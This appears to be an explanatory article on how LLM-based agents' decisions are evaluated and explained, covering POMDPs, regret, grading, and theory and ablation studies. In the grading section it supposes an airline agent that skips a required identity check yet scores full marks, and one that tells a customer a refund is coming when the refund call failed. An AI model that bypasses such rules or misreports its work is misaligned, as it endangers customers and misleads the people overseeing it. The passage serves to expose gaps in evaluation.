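# How the decision-making of LLM-based agents is evaluated, tested and explained

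## What an LLM-based agent is and what counts as evidence about its decisions

An LLM-based agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts in steps. The model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and receives the result before choosing again. Companies use such agents to write software, gather research material, operate desktop programs and handle customer requests. These jobs require a series of decisions that have effects outside the conversation, such as changing a file or sending money to someone's card. Evaluating these decisions has become a field of study, which *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) places at the intersection of natural language processing, human-computer interaction and software engineering.

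The word "agent" has no settled meaning in AI. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that runs a fixed script and calls a language model once might fit OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's. The loop in which the model repeatedly chooses its next step is essential for studying decisions, because without it there is only one output to judge.

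### The agent loop and the scaffold

In an invented example, an airline puts an agent on its customer chat. The agent may look up bookings, must verify a customer's identity before any refund, and must answer the customer. Its available actions are looking up a booking, running an identity check, issuing a refund and sending a message.

Each turn of the loop begins with an observation, which is either a message from the customer or the output of a tool. Ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness"), adds this observation to a prompt that already contains the airline's rules, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far. The scaffold then calls the model, which writes a continuation, often some reasoning followed by an action in a fixed format, such as a refund call with a booking number and an amount. The scaffold parses this text and runs the tool if it finds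 a valid call. If the format is wrong, it may return an error message and call the model again. The tool's output becomes the next observation, and the loop repeats until the agent stops, the customer leaves or the scaffold reaches a step limit.

So the scaffold affects every decision. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) writes an agent's overall behaviour as a combination of two components, one from the model and one from the scaffold, which governs prompting, memory and the routing of tool calls. The tools themselves count as part of the environment. Suppose two airlines build agents on the same model, but one scaffold keeps the whole conversation in the prompt and the other keeps only the last five entries. In a long exchange, a failed identity check may drop out of the second agent's prompt, and that agent may then pay the refund. A score for either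 agent therefore measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also stresses.

### The formal model: states, observations and policies

The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process has states, actions and rewards, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In a POMDP, the agent never sees the state itself, only observations that reveal some of it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. A robot that reacts only to its current view will do the same thing in all of these corridors, so to do better it must remember what it has done and seen.

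For the airline agent the state includes the booking database and some facts about the customer, among them whether the person typing really owns the booking. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, divide the state of their customer-service tasks in just this way, into a database part and a user part. In symbols, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the environment as

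$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \Omega, \mathcal{O}, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The transition function $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and the reward function $\mathcal{R}$ scores how good an action is in a state. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, $\mathcal{O}$ gives their probabilities, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

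A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action from the goal and the history so far. With $g$ for the goal, $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ for everything earlier, the policy is

$$\pi(a_t \mid g, h_t, o_t).$$

History matters because it carries evidence about the hidden state. Kaelbling and colleagues summarise that evidence in a belief state $b$, a probability for each state the world might be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief in a state $s'$ is

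$$b'(s') \propto \mathcal{O}(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Suppose that 2% of refund requests come from impostors, and that the identity check passes 99% of true owners and 1% of impostors. If the check passes, the chance that the agent is dealing with an impostor falls from one in 50 to about one in 5,000; if it fails, the chance rises to about two in three. The check doesn't change the booking, but it is very useful for the decision that follows. It also takes up the customer's time. The POMDP has no separate category for information-gathering actions, and Kaelbling and colleagues count this as a strength because, in general, every action both informs the agent and affects the world.

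An LLM-based agent usually has no explicit table of beliefs. Its policy works directly on the text of the history, and on this basis *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats the conversation itself as what the agent acts on. In principle the agent loses nothing, because the full history contains all the evidence needed to compute the belief, but the prompt has a limited length and the policy can't use whatever the scaffold cuts.

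### How a text predictor yields a policy

The policy comes from ordinary text generation. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Given tokens $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_i$, it assigns a probability $p_\theta(\ell_{i+1} \mid \ell_1, \ldots, \ell_i)$ to each possible next token, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probability. Developers usually then train the model further, for example to follow instructions.

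At work, the agent's model receives the goal, the history and the observation as one text $x$. An early description of this arrangement is *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022), in which the goal, past actions and current observation all become strings of words for a pretrained model. If the model writes some reasoning $y$ before it acts, then the probability of an action is

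$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, p_\theta(a \mid x, y),$$

which adds up all the lines of reasoning that could have led there. Each factor is a product of next-token probabilities. Since the scaffold normally samples from these probabilities, the same request can lead to different actions on different days.

The weights stay fixed while the agent works, but its behaviour can still adapt. Suppose the refund tool rejects "240" with an error message stating that amounts must be in cents, and the agent tries again with "24000". The agent corrected its input using text in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

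### One trajectory of the airline agent

A trajectory is the full record of one run. In the run below, a customer wants a refund for booking K7, and everything goes as the airline wants.

| Step | State | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K7 paid (€240) and refundable; no refund yet; the customer owns K7 | The customer asks for a refund on K7 | Look up K7 |
| 1 | No change | Record for K7: €240 paid, refundable fare | Run the identity check |
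| 2 | No change; the check leaves no mark on the booking | Check passed | Refund €240 |
| 3 | Refund of €240 on record | Refund confirmed | Tell the customer that €240 will return to the card |
| 4 | Refund on record; customer informed | The customer closes the chat | None |

The agent sees the observation column and its own actions, but it never sees the fact in the first row that the customer owns K7. Papers differ on whether states belong in the record. *GABench* (2026) includes the first and last states in its notation, while *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) writes a trajectory as the goal followed by observation-action pairs. The difference matters in practice because the builder of a testbed can log the true state at each step, while an auditor who receives only an agent's transcript has to reconstruct it.

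### Reward, success rate and regret

Reward is a number that scores what happened. The general theory allows a reward at every step, and the value of a policy is then the expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Many tasks for LLM-based agents are simpler and give a single reward at the end, as in the setting of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026). For the airline agent one could award 1 if the bookings end up as they should and the customer has received a correct answer, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, $J(\pi)$ is then just the probability of success. The success rate estimates that probability from $n$ runs with rewards $r^{(1)}, \ldots, r^{(n)}$:

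$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r^{(i)}.$$

A success rate of 80% may be poor or excellent, depending on what was achievable. Regret brings in that comparison. It is the reward an agent loses, summed over time, compared with the best policy $\pi^*$. Over $K$ tasks with goals $g_1, \ldots, g_K$, in a slightly simplified form of the definition that He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Actions*, use,

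$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi^*, g_k) - J(\pi_k, g_k)\right],$$

where $J(\pi, g)$ is the value of a policy on one goal and $\pi_k$ is the agent's policy by the time it reaches task $k$. If the best policy settles 98% of requests and the agent settles 80%, the agent loses 0.18 per request and 180 over a thousand. An agent that never improves goes on losing at that rate, so its regret grows in a straight line. If the shortfall instead shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, the total after a thousand requests is only about 11. Theorists call this slower growth sublinear, and it means that the average loss per task tends to zero.

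Regret is the more informative measure, but calculating it requires knowing how well the best policy would do. Experimenters can work this out for a small game but not for a realistic task such as handling a month of airline correspondence, so reports on realistic tasks give success rates instead.

### Why grading an agent differs from grading an answer

Grading an answer means comparing one text with a standard. Mohammadi and colleagues liken this to testing an engine, and evaluating an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that measuring text outputs is not enough once a system makes sequential decisions in a changing environment. The airline example shows why evaluating an agent is harder.

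The agent's actions change the state of its environment, so its closing message is weak evidence of what it did. It can send a customer a message that a refund is on its way even though the refund call failed. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. If a flight-booking agent ends with a message that the flight is booked, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

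Mistakes also carry forward. If the agent misreads K7 as K1 at the start, every later step may be sensible but apply to the wrong booking. As a rough guide, an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.95 completes ten steps without an error about 60% of the time, and twenty about 36%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and undo it, but some mistakes, such as a payment to a stranger, cannot be undone.

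More than one sequence of actions can be correct. For example, the agent could have checked the customer's identity before it looked up the booking. A grader that requires the exact order in the table would fail that run. Yao and colleagues avoid this by comparing the final database with the one a correct run should leave, and by checking that the agent's messages contain the required information.

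Grading only the end has its own problem, because an agent can break a rule and still reach the correct end. Suppose the agent in the run above skips step 1 and goes straight from the record to the refund. Because the customer does own K7, the right amount still reaches the right card and the final bookings are identical, so a grader that looks only at the end gives full marks. If 2% of refund requests come from impostors, an agent that always skips the check can still reach the correct end in 98% of cases, while breaking the airline's rule every time. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own scheme, where an agent may earn the reward even if it acted without the customer's explicit confirmation. One repair is to grade the path as well. For example, a sample refund task from Anthropic requires a call to an identity-verification tool in addition to a processed refund. The grader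 must then require only the steps that the rules require, or it will again penalize harmless variation.

### Three questions and the evidence for each

The agent that skips the check would score very well on success rate, so whether an agent decides well and whether it stays within its limits are separate questions. A third question is why a model trained on text can make decisions at all. The answer affects how far we can expect good results to carry over to new tasks.

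Controlled tests of how well agents decide use small problems with a known best policy, so an experimenter can measure regret and identify the kind of mistake. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading rule, can show how often an agent completes work that resembles a real job. Audits of benchmarks can show whether a high score reflects the ability being tested or a flaw in the tasks or the grader. Repeated runs with the same request, or slightly changed versions of it, can show how much a success depended on luck.

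Proofs can help explain why a text predictor is able to make decisions. They can show that, under stated assumptions about the training data and the environment, next-token prediction produces a policy with limited regret. Ablations, experiments that remove one component and keep the rest, can show whether pretraining is responsible for an agent's performance. Explanations of single decisions use traces, stated reasoning and the model's internal activity, and at their best they can show which information a decision depended on.

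To enforce the limits, the airline could add a guardrail, a check outside the model that blocks every refund until the identity check has passed. Guardrails can show that certain actions will not occur, as long as every such action has to pass through them. Behavioural tests give an agent a chance to break a rule and can show whether it does so in the situations the testers thought of. Observing agents in use can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but the causes are often hard to establish without controlled conditions.

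## Theory of why a model trained to predict text can choose actions

The next-token prediction objective doesn't include goals or consequences, yet a model pretrained on it often picks sensible actions in an agent loop. Theorists have approached this puzzle from two directions. He et al. start from the training data and derive what a perfect predictor of such data would do when an agent prompts it for an action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent that already reaches its goals and derives what information its policy must contain. Both results are proofs, and it is still unclear how closely real language models match their assumptions.

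### Prediction as imitation of experts

He and colleagues divide an agent into a Planner, an Actor and a Reporter. The Planner is a language model that reads a task and writes subgoals in text. The Actor carries out each subgoal through smaller actions, and the Reporter describes the resulting state to the Planner in text. If the task is to move a teapot from a stove to a shelf, the Planner might write "grasp the teapot" and then "lift the teapot", and a robot arm would carry out each subgoal. In the airline example, the Planner would write "verify the customer", the tools would act as the Actor, and the scaffold would report their results. The analysis covers only the Planner's choices, so each subgoal counts as one action $a$.

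The Planner starts without knowing how its surroundings respond. "Verify the customer" may succeed almost every time at one airline and fail often at another, because the two airlines run different software. The model represents all such differences with a hidden variable $z$, which takes one of finitely many values in a set $Z$. Who owns a booking changes from customer to customer, but $z$ stays the same over $T$ tasks. The prompt $x$ contains the record of all earlier tasks as well as the current one.

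The central assumption is that each pretraining record comes from one situation $z$ and contains a run of tasks with their observations and actions, where an expert who knows $z$ supplies the best action for that situation at every step. The language model learns to predict the expert's action, but the record does not include $z$.

Suppose that training succeeds perfectly, so that the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies in this data. To predict the expert's next action without being told $z$, the model must average over the situations that could have produced the text so far:

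$$\pi_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid x) = \sum_{z \in Z} \pi^*_z(a \mid g, h, o)\; P(z \mid x).$$

Here $\pi^*_z$ is the policy of the expert for situation $z$, and $P(z \mid x)$ is the posterior probability of $z$ given the prompt $x$. He and colleagues call this Bayesian aggregated imitation learning. The formula follows from the rules of probability if the data have the assumed form. It describes the model's outputs and does not require the network to store a list of situations.

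Take an invented case with two kinds of airline, equally common in the training data. At a reliable airline the identity check completes 80% of the time, and at an unreliable one 20%. The agent's prompt shows one completed check, so the posterior is 0.8 for "reliable" and 0.2 for "unreliable". An expert at a reliable airline runs the check with probability 0.9. An expert at an unreliable airline does so with probability 0.2 and otherwise passes the customer to a human colleague. The model then runs the check with probability

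$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

If that check times out, the evidence for the two kinds of airline is equal again, so the posterior returns to 0.5 for each and the probability of running another check drops to 0.55. The agent relies less on the tool after it fails, although its weights haven't changed. On this account, in-context learning is Bayesian inference about which situation the prompt comes from.

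Averaging over the experts gives exactly the same action probabilities as drawing one situation at random from the posterior and copying its expert. An agent that is 80% sure of its situation therefore acts like the expert for the other situation one time in five. That may be harmless when the agent is choosing between two ways of looking up a booking. But if one of the actions is an irreversible payment, a careful decision-maker would consider how much harm a mistake would do, which the formula leaves out.

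### Why expert advice alone can fail

A model that imitates experts may not investigate its situation, because the experts already knew theirs and had no need to. Suppose each airline has 100 offices with numeric codes, only one office can approve unusual refunds, and its code differs between airlines. In the training records, the expert knows the code and writes it immediately. A model with no evidence about its own airline gives each of the 100 codes equal probability and picks one. It gives no probability to a directory lookup, which would find the code in one step, because no expert ever performed one. If each failed attempt rules out only the code that was tried, and the agent gets one attempt per customer, it fails about 50 customers on average before it finds the right office.

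He and colleagues prove that the loss from such behaviour can be large. For any number of tasks $T$, there is an environment in which a Planner that always follows the language model's advice has regret of at least

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\ge\; 0.5\,T\left(1 - \frac{1}{|Z|}\right)^{T},$$

where $|Z|$ is the number of possible situations. The last factor equals the chance that $T$ independent guesses among $|Z|$ options all miss. With 100 situations and 100 tasks, the bound is about 18 units of reward, where a single step can earn at most one unit.

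The paper's abstract calls this linear regret, which is accurate only when the number of situations grows along with the number of tasks. If $|Z| = T$, the last factor approaches $1/e$, or about 0.37, and the guaranteed loss grows by roughly 0.18 per task. If the number of situations stays at 100 while $T$ rises to 1,000, the guaranteed loss is only 0.02. So the result shows that imitation doesn't prevent losses when the agent could be in very many situations and has little time to tell them apart, but it doesn't show that an imitating agent keeps failing forever in a small, fixed world.

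He and colleagues also cite a more favourable result for pure imitation. In earlier work by Lee and colleagues, transformers pretrained to make decisions reached an average regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, with situations weighted by how common they are. A good average might satisfy an airline that runs thousands of similar agents, but a customer of the one airline with an odd system would want a guarantee that covers every situation. He and colleagues add exploration to obtain this stronger guarantee.

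Their remedy is for the Planner to set the model's advice aside now and then. Before each task, with a small probability $\epsilon$, it switches to an exploration policy for the whole task, and the results go into the prompt like any others. The exploration policy has to be informative. For any two situations, the trajectories it produces must differ in distribution by at least a margin $\eta$, measured by the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A directory lookup would easily qualify in the example above. The proof also needs a constant $c$ that limits how much more common one situation can be than another at the outset. With $H$ steps per task, regret in every situation is then at most of the order of

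$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\eta}\,\log\!\left(c\,|Z|\sqrt{T}\right)}.$$

The growth rate comes from how often the Planner explores. The theorem sets

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{H \log\left(c\,|Z|\sqrt{T}\right)}{T\,\eta}},$$

which falls as $T$ grows. For tasks of five steps, 100 equally common situations and $\eta = 0.5$, the Planner explores in about 10% of tasks if it has 10,000 to do, and in about 1% if it has a million. One exploratory task can lose at most $H$ units of reward. Multiplying $H$ by the expected number of exploratory tasks, $\epsilon T$, gives the regret bound above. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two branches, which would make the Planner explore most of the time. The theorem has them the right way round.)

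This guarantee applies to the combination of a model and a scaffold that forces exploration, because the model's own advice stays the same. It also accounts only for the reward lost through exploration. An airline could let its agent try an unfamiliar lookup tool, but it wouldn't let the agent send trial refunds to strangers to learn how the payment system responds.

Because real training is imperfect, He and colleagues include a second term in the bound, of order $H^2 T \Delta$, where $\Delta$ measures the errors of the pretrained Planner and Reporter. This term grows linearly with the number of tasks. With $H = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.001$, and ignoring constants, it adds 25 units of regret per thousand tasks. Only better pretraining reduces that rate, not further use of the agent. The average regret per task therefore tends towards a floor set by the quality of pretraining rather than towards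 zero.

### What competence implies about a world model

In a variant of the theory, the model predicts the next observation instead of the expert's next action. The Planner uses these predictions to simulate several courses of action and picks the one that scores best under a reward the user specified. The same averaging formula applies, with each possible environment's behaviour in place of each expert's policy. The data need not include experts, because ordinary records of events in sequence are enough.

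An agent that works this way uses a world model, which predicts how the environment changes after each action. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need one. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues prove that agents with a certain breadth of competence must have a world model, because anyone who can query such an agent's policy can reconstruct one from it.

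The setting is a finite environment that the agent observes fully, with fixed transition probabilities and every state reachable from every other. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these sub-goals in a fixed order. A goal may also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

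The failure rate $\delta$ measures competence relative to the best possible policy. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ at depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\text{agent reaches the goal}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ reaches the goal}).$$

If the best policy reaches some goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must reach it at least 72% of the time. The definition applies regardless of how the agent works or was trained.

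Let $P$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. From the agent's policy alone one can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ whose error satisfies, for any depth above one,

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound at depth 2 is about 0.75, which is uninformative because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. The bound falls to about 0.11 at depth 51 and about 0.05 at depth 201. The policy of an agent that is competent over longer chains of sub-goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

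The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often a certain tool call times out, and the true rate is 30%. The outsider asks the agent either to take action $a$ first and then see at most $k$ timeouts in 100 calls, or to take action $b$ first and then see more than $k$. The agent cannot influence the timeouts, so its only real decision is the first action, which reveals the alternative it is pursuing.

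The outsider then repeats the question with increasing $k$. At $k = 29$, the chance of at most 29 timeouts is 0.46 and the chance of more is 0.54. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.54$, or about 0.48, so it has to open with $b$. At $k = 30$, the chances are 0.55 and 0.45 and the agent must reach at least 0.49, so it has to open with $a$. From the switch at 30 out of 100, the outsider can infer a timeout rate of about 30% without looking at the agent's weights or internal activity. The chain has a depth of 201, because it contains one opening action and two sub-goals per call. The actual error is far smaller than the 0.05 that the general formula allows. For small failure rates and deep goals, a sharper analysis gives an error of order $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

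The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. At depth 201 with $\delta = 0.1$, the formula allows an error of about 0.015 when the true probability is 0.02. In the airline example, 2% of refund requests come from impostors, so an error of that size could make impostors look almost nonexistent or nearly twice as common as they are. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may never have to learn some low-probability transitions. This is a problem for safety because the accidents that matter most are often rare.

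They tested the reconstruction on an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then recovered the transition probabilities with a simplified form of the questioning. At depth 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, but the estimates were still good wherever the agents did well on average. This suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. However, the agents were not language models, and each had an explicit world model by design. The experiment therefore tests the extraction method but leaves open whether a language model trained on text contains a world model.

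The theorem is about the information a policy contains and doesn't establish how an agent uses it. The transition probabilities can be deduced from a policy even if no part of the network uses them when the agent chooses an action. To find out whether a language model represents the state of its world internally, researchers need other tools, such as probes of its activations.

### Short horizons, random choices and hidden states

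Richens and colleagues prove, however, that when an agent cares only about the next step, even a perfect policy places no limits on the transition probabilities. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If all actions have the same chance of success, any first action is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%. A chatbot that picks a good reply to each message in isolation could therefore do its job without a world model. The argument for world models applies only to tasks that require several steps in order.

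The original theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and sees the full state. Neither is true of a typical LLM-based agent, because the scaffold samples the model's output and the agent sees only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

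If the agent can choose randomly, its failure rate must be below 0.5. An agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin would have a failure rate of exactly 0.5, and its answers would reveal nothing. Below that rate, the questioner looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent's more frequent opening action changes. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the guarantee is looser. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

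The extension to hidden states has the same bound, and it applies even in a world where every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states rather than to what the agent sees, so an agent may reach a goal without receiving any sign that it has done so. There is also no penalty for taking a long time. For the particular goals in the proof, an agent only has to choose the right first action, which depends on the true probabilities, and can then wander at random until it happens to pass through the required states. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without any model of the world. A time penalty might also break the result. These conditions are quite different from those of a customer-service agent, which receives both instructions and feedback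 as text and has to help customers without long delays.

Cifuentes also reduces the competence that the theorem requires. The original either-or goals contain a huge number of alternatives, because 30 timeouts can fall among 100 calls in very many orders. Simpler goals offer just two, such as several timeouts in a row or several responses in a row. For agents that don't randomise, these goals are enough to recover the probabilities with an error of order $\log n / n$, which shrinks faster than the original bound. This makes the conclusion harder to avoid, since an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals before a model of its world can be recovered from its policy.

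### How well the assumptions fit language models

Real training data are messier than the proofs assume. He et al. suggest that sources such as Wikipedia can supply the expert knowledge, but most text doesn't consist of decisions paired with the best action. It includes novices' choices, bad advice and fiction. A model that predicted this mixture perfectly would imitate whoever seemed most likely to be writing, and its actions would be only as good as that writer's. Developers' later training may push the model towards imitating competent writers, but the theorem doesn't cover that stage.

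Ordinary text also differs from the assumed data in what past actions reveal about the situation. In the assumed data, the actions inside each record come from a policy that doesn't depend on $z$, and the expert's choices appear only as the answers to predict. Past actions therefore give no information about the situation beyond the results they produced. In ordinary text, the person acting usually knows something about the situation, so their actions are evidence about it. If a clerk's log shows a refund request sent to office 17, that is good evidence that office 17 handles refunds. A model that has learned this pattern could treat its own earlier guess of "17" in the prompt as evidence that 17 is right, and assign 17 a higher probability without any new information.

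The bound for imperfect pretraining also requires that the prompts an agent receives in use not be much rarer in the pretraining data, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the mismatch. Agents may not always meet this condition, since a prompt filled with 50 tool outputs from a company's private booking system may resemble little in the pretraining data. He and colleagues acknowledge that a Planner can't plan precisely beyond the range of its training data.

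Both lines of theory also assume that the environment doesn't change. Airlines change their fare rules and replace their software, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. An agent that knows the old system's probabilities perfectly may be badly wrong about the new one. Richens and colleagues distinguish pursuing new goals in one environment from adapting to a changed environment. They argue that adapting requires strictly more knowledge, including causal knowledge that can't always be inferred from transition probabilities.

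The world-model theorem assumes that an agent is competent, so it can't explain where competence comes from, and it may be of little use for an agent whose mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent keeps 95% of the best policy's chance of success at each sub-goal, and so only $0.95^n$ of it after $n$ sub-goals. With $P = 0.5$, the formula gives an error bound that falls to about 0.27 at a depth of around 20 and rises at greater depths. At 99% per sub-goal the lowest value is about 0.12, and at 99.9% about 0.04. The theorem therefore gives a tight error bound only for agents that are already very reliable over long chains of steps. Using it to audit an agent would also be laborious, because even the artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, each with its own series of questions.

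Recent work has tried to address difficulties in the Bayesian account by adapting it to how language models behave. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studies agents that repeatedly play the same game against one another. Classical theory assumes that each player forms beliefs about its opponents and chooses the best response to them. Kang considers this unrealistic for language models because their actions come from sampling. He assumes instead that an agent draws one hypothesis about its opponents from its posterior and responds to that, which is close to the mixture of experts that He and colleagues derive. Kang proves that play still comes close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run, a state in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

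The conditions are again strong. Each agent's initial beliefs must give some weight to what its opponents will really do, and the theorem excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that only predicts its opponent's next move and responds to it will still reach an equilibrium of the single round, but not the other equilibria that repeated play allows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the single-round equilibrium is mutual betrayal, because each player does better in any one round by betraying the other. Cooperation can be stable only among players who take later rounds into account.

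Kang simulated five repeated games in which copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other, and reports that the results match the theory. The agents that planned over the whole game used an explicit procedure for sampling hypotheses and evaluating replies. Their success is good evidence that the procedure works, but weaker evidence that a language model would reason this way without it.

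Kang also reviews other evidence against treating a language model as an ideal Bayesian decision-maker. Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions systematically fail to match their stated probabilities. Ge and colleagues found that models often depart far from maximising expected reward and are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Kang uses these results to support the sampling assumption. Random sampling does explain some inconsistency, but sensitivity to wording is harder to interpret. It could fit the Bayesian account if wording is also evidence, since an oddly phrased request suggests a different author and situation. But if any change in behaviour can count as a response to some hidden situation, the account rules out very little.

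To test the account, an experimenter has to fix the possible situations in advance and calculate what a Bayesian agent would do. This is feasible in small decision problems, where researchers have measured the regret of language models directly and linked it to follow-the-perturbed-leader, a classical algorithm that adds random noise to past results and picks the best option. None of the proofs establishes that real agents owe their ability to pretraining on text rather than to later training on the task, which would have to be tested with an ablation.

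## Experiments that take pretraining away

Suppose the airline further trains a pretrained model on 20,000 records of well-handled refund requests. To find out what pretraining adds, it could run an ablation by training a second copy of the network on the same records, starting from random weights. If the pretrained model then handled more new requests correctly, pretraining would be the likely reason.

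### Household tasks with and without pretrained weights

*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* reports an early experiment of this kind. It used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the starting point for policies in two simulated worlds. VirtualHome is a 3D household where the agent is given goals such as putting two apples in the fridge. The agent sees only the objects in view and has at most 70 steps. BabyAI is a 2D grid where the agent follows instructions such as putting a blue key next to a purple ball.

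GPT-2 read its inputs as a sequence, and a new layer turned its averaged output into a choice of verb and object rather than text. For VirtualHome, the researchers trained the whole network on 20,000 demonstrations from a planning program that had been given the effects of every action. They ran 100 tasks under each of five random seeds for every test set. The hardest set contained new combinations of familiar parts. For example, plates and fridges both appeared in the training goals, but a plate inside a fridge did not.

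The pretrained policy did well on these novel tasks, and the researchers tested three possible reasons: the English wording of the inputs, their sequential form and the pretrained weights.

To test whether the benefit of pretraining came from knowing English, the researchers replaced every word in the inputs with an index number in one version and with a random word in another, which turned a description of a fork on a table into "brought wise character trees fine yet". With all 20,000 demonstrations, the policy completed 58.2% of novel tasks from plain text, 57.8% from index numbers and 58.8% from scrambled words. With only 500 demonstrations, plain text had a modest advantage, at 22.2% against 18.0% for index numbers and 18.6% for scrambled words.

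The scrambling always turned a given word, such as "fork", into the same wrong word, so the network could learn the new vocabulary from enough examples. The result therefore shows that English wording is unnecessary when demonstrations are plentiful. Wording probably matters far more to an airline agent that works from written instructions alone, because it has no demonstrations to learn from.

The other two tests changed the form of the input and the starting weights. These are the success rates in VirtualHome:

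| Version of the policy | Familiar tasks | Novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights, sequential text input | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Input averaged instead of sequential | 74.0% | 2.0% |
| Random starting weights | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| Pretrained weights kept frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |

For the second row, the researchers averaged the goal into a single vector and did the same with the history and the observation. Success on novel tasks fell to 2.0%. This drop reflects a loss of information as well as the loss of sequence. "Apple in the fridge, plate on the table" and "plate in the fridge, apple on the table" contain the same words, so their averages can be identical, and the network may be unable to distinguish the two goals.

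The third row shows the ablation of pretraining itself. The network that started from random weights scored 11.2 points lower than the pretrained one on novel tasks and 3.2 points higher on familiar tasks. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so chance in the selection of tasks would typically shift a difference between two versions by about three points. The 11.2-point gap is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the 3.2-point gap could easily be. Pretraining apparently did nothing for tasks like those the network had been trained on, but it did help the network recombine what it had learned. A network with no training on text before the demonstrations still completed 47% of the novel tasks.

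The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a 43.6% improvement from starting with a language model. But that comparison is between pretrained GPT-2 and simpler neural networks without pretraining, so both the architecture and the starting weights differ. The paper also writes its 11.2-point drop as "11.2%", which suggests that the 43.6% is in points too. If so, pretraining explains only about a quarter of the 43.6-point gain.

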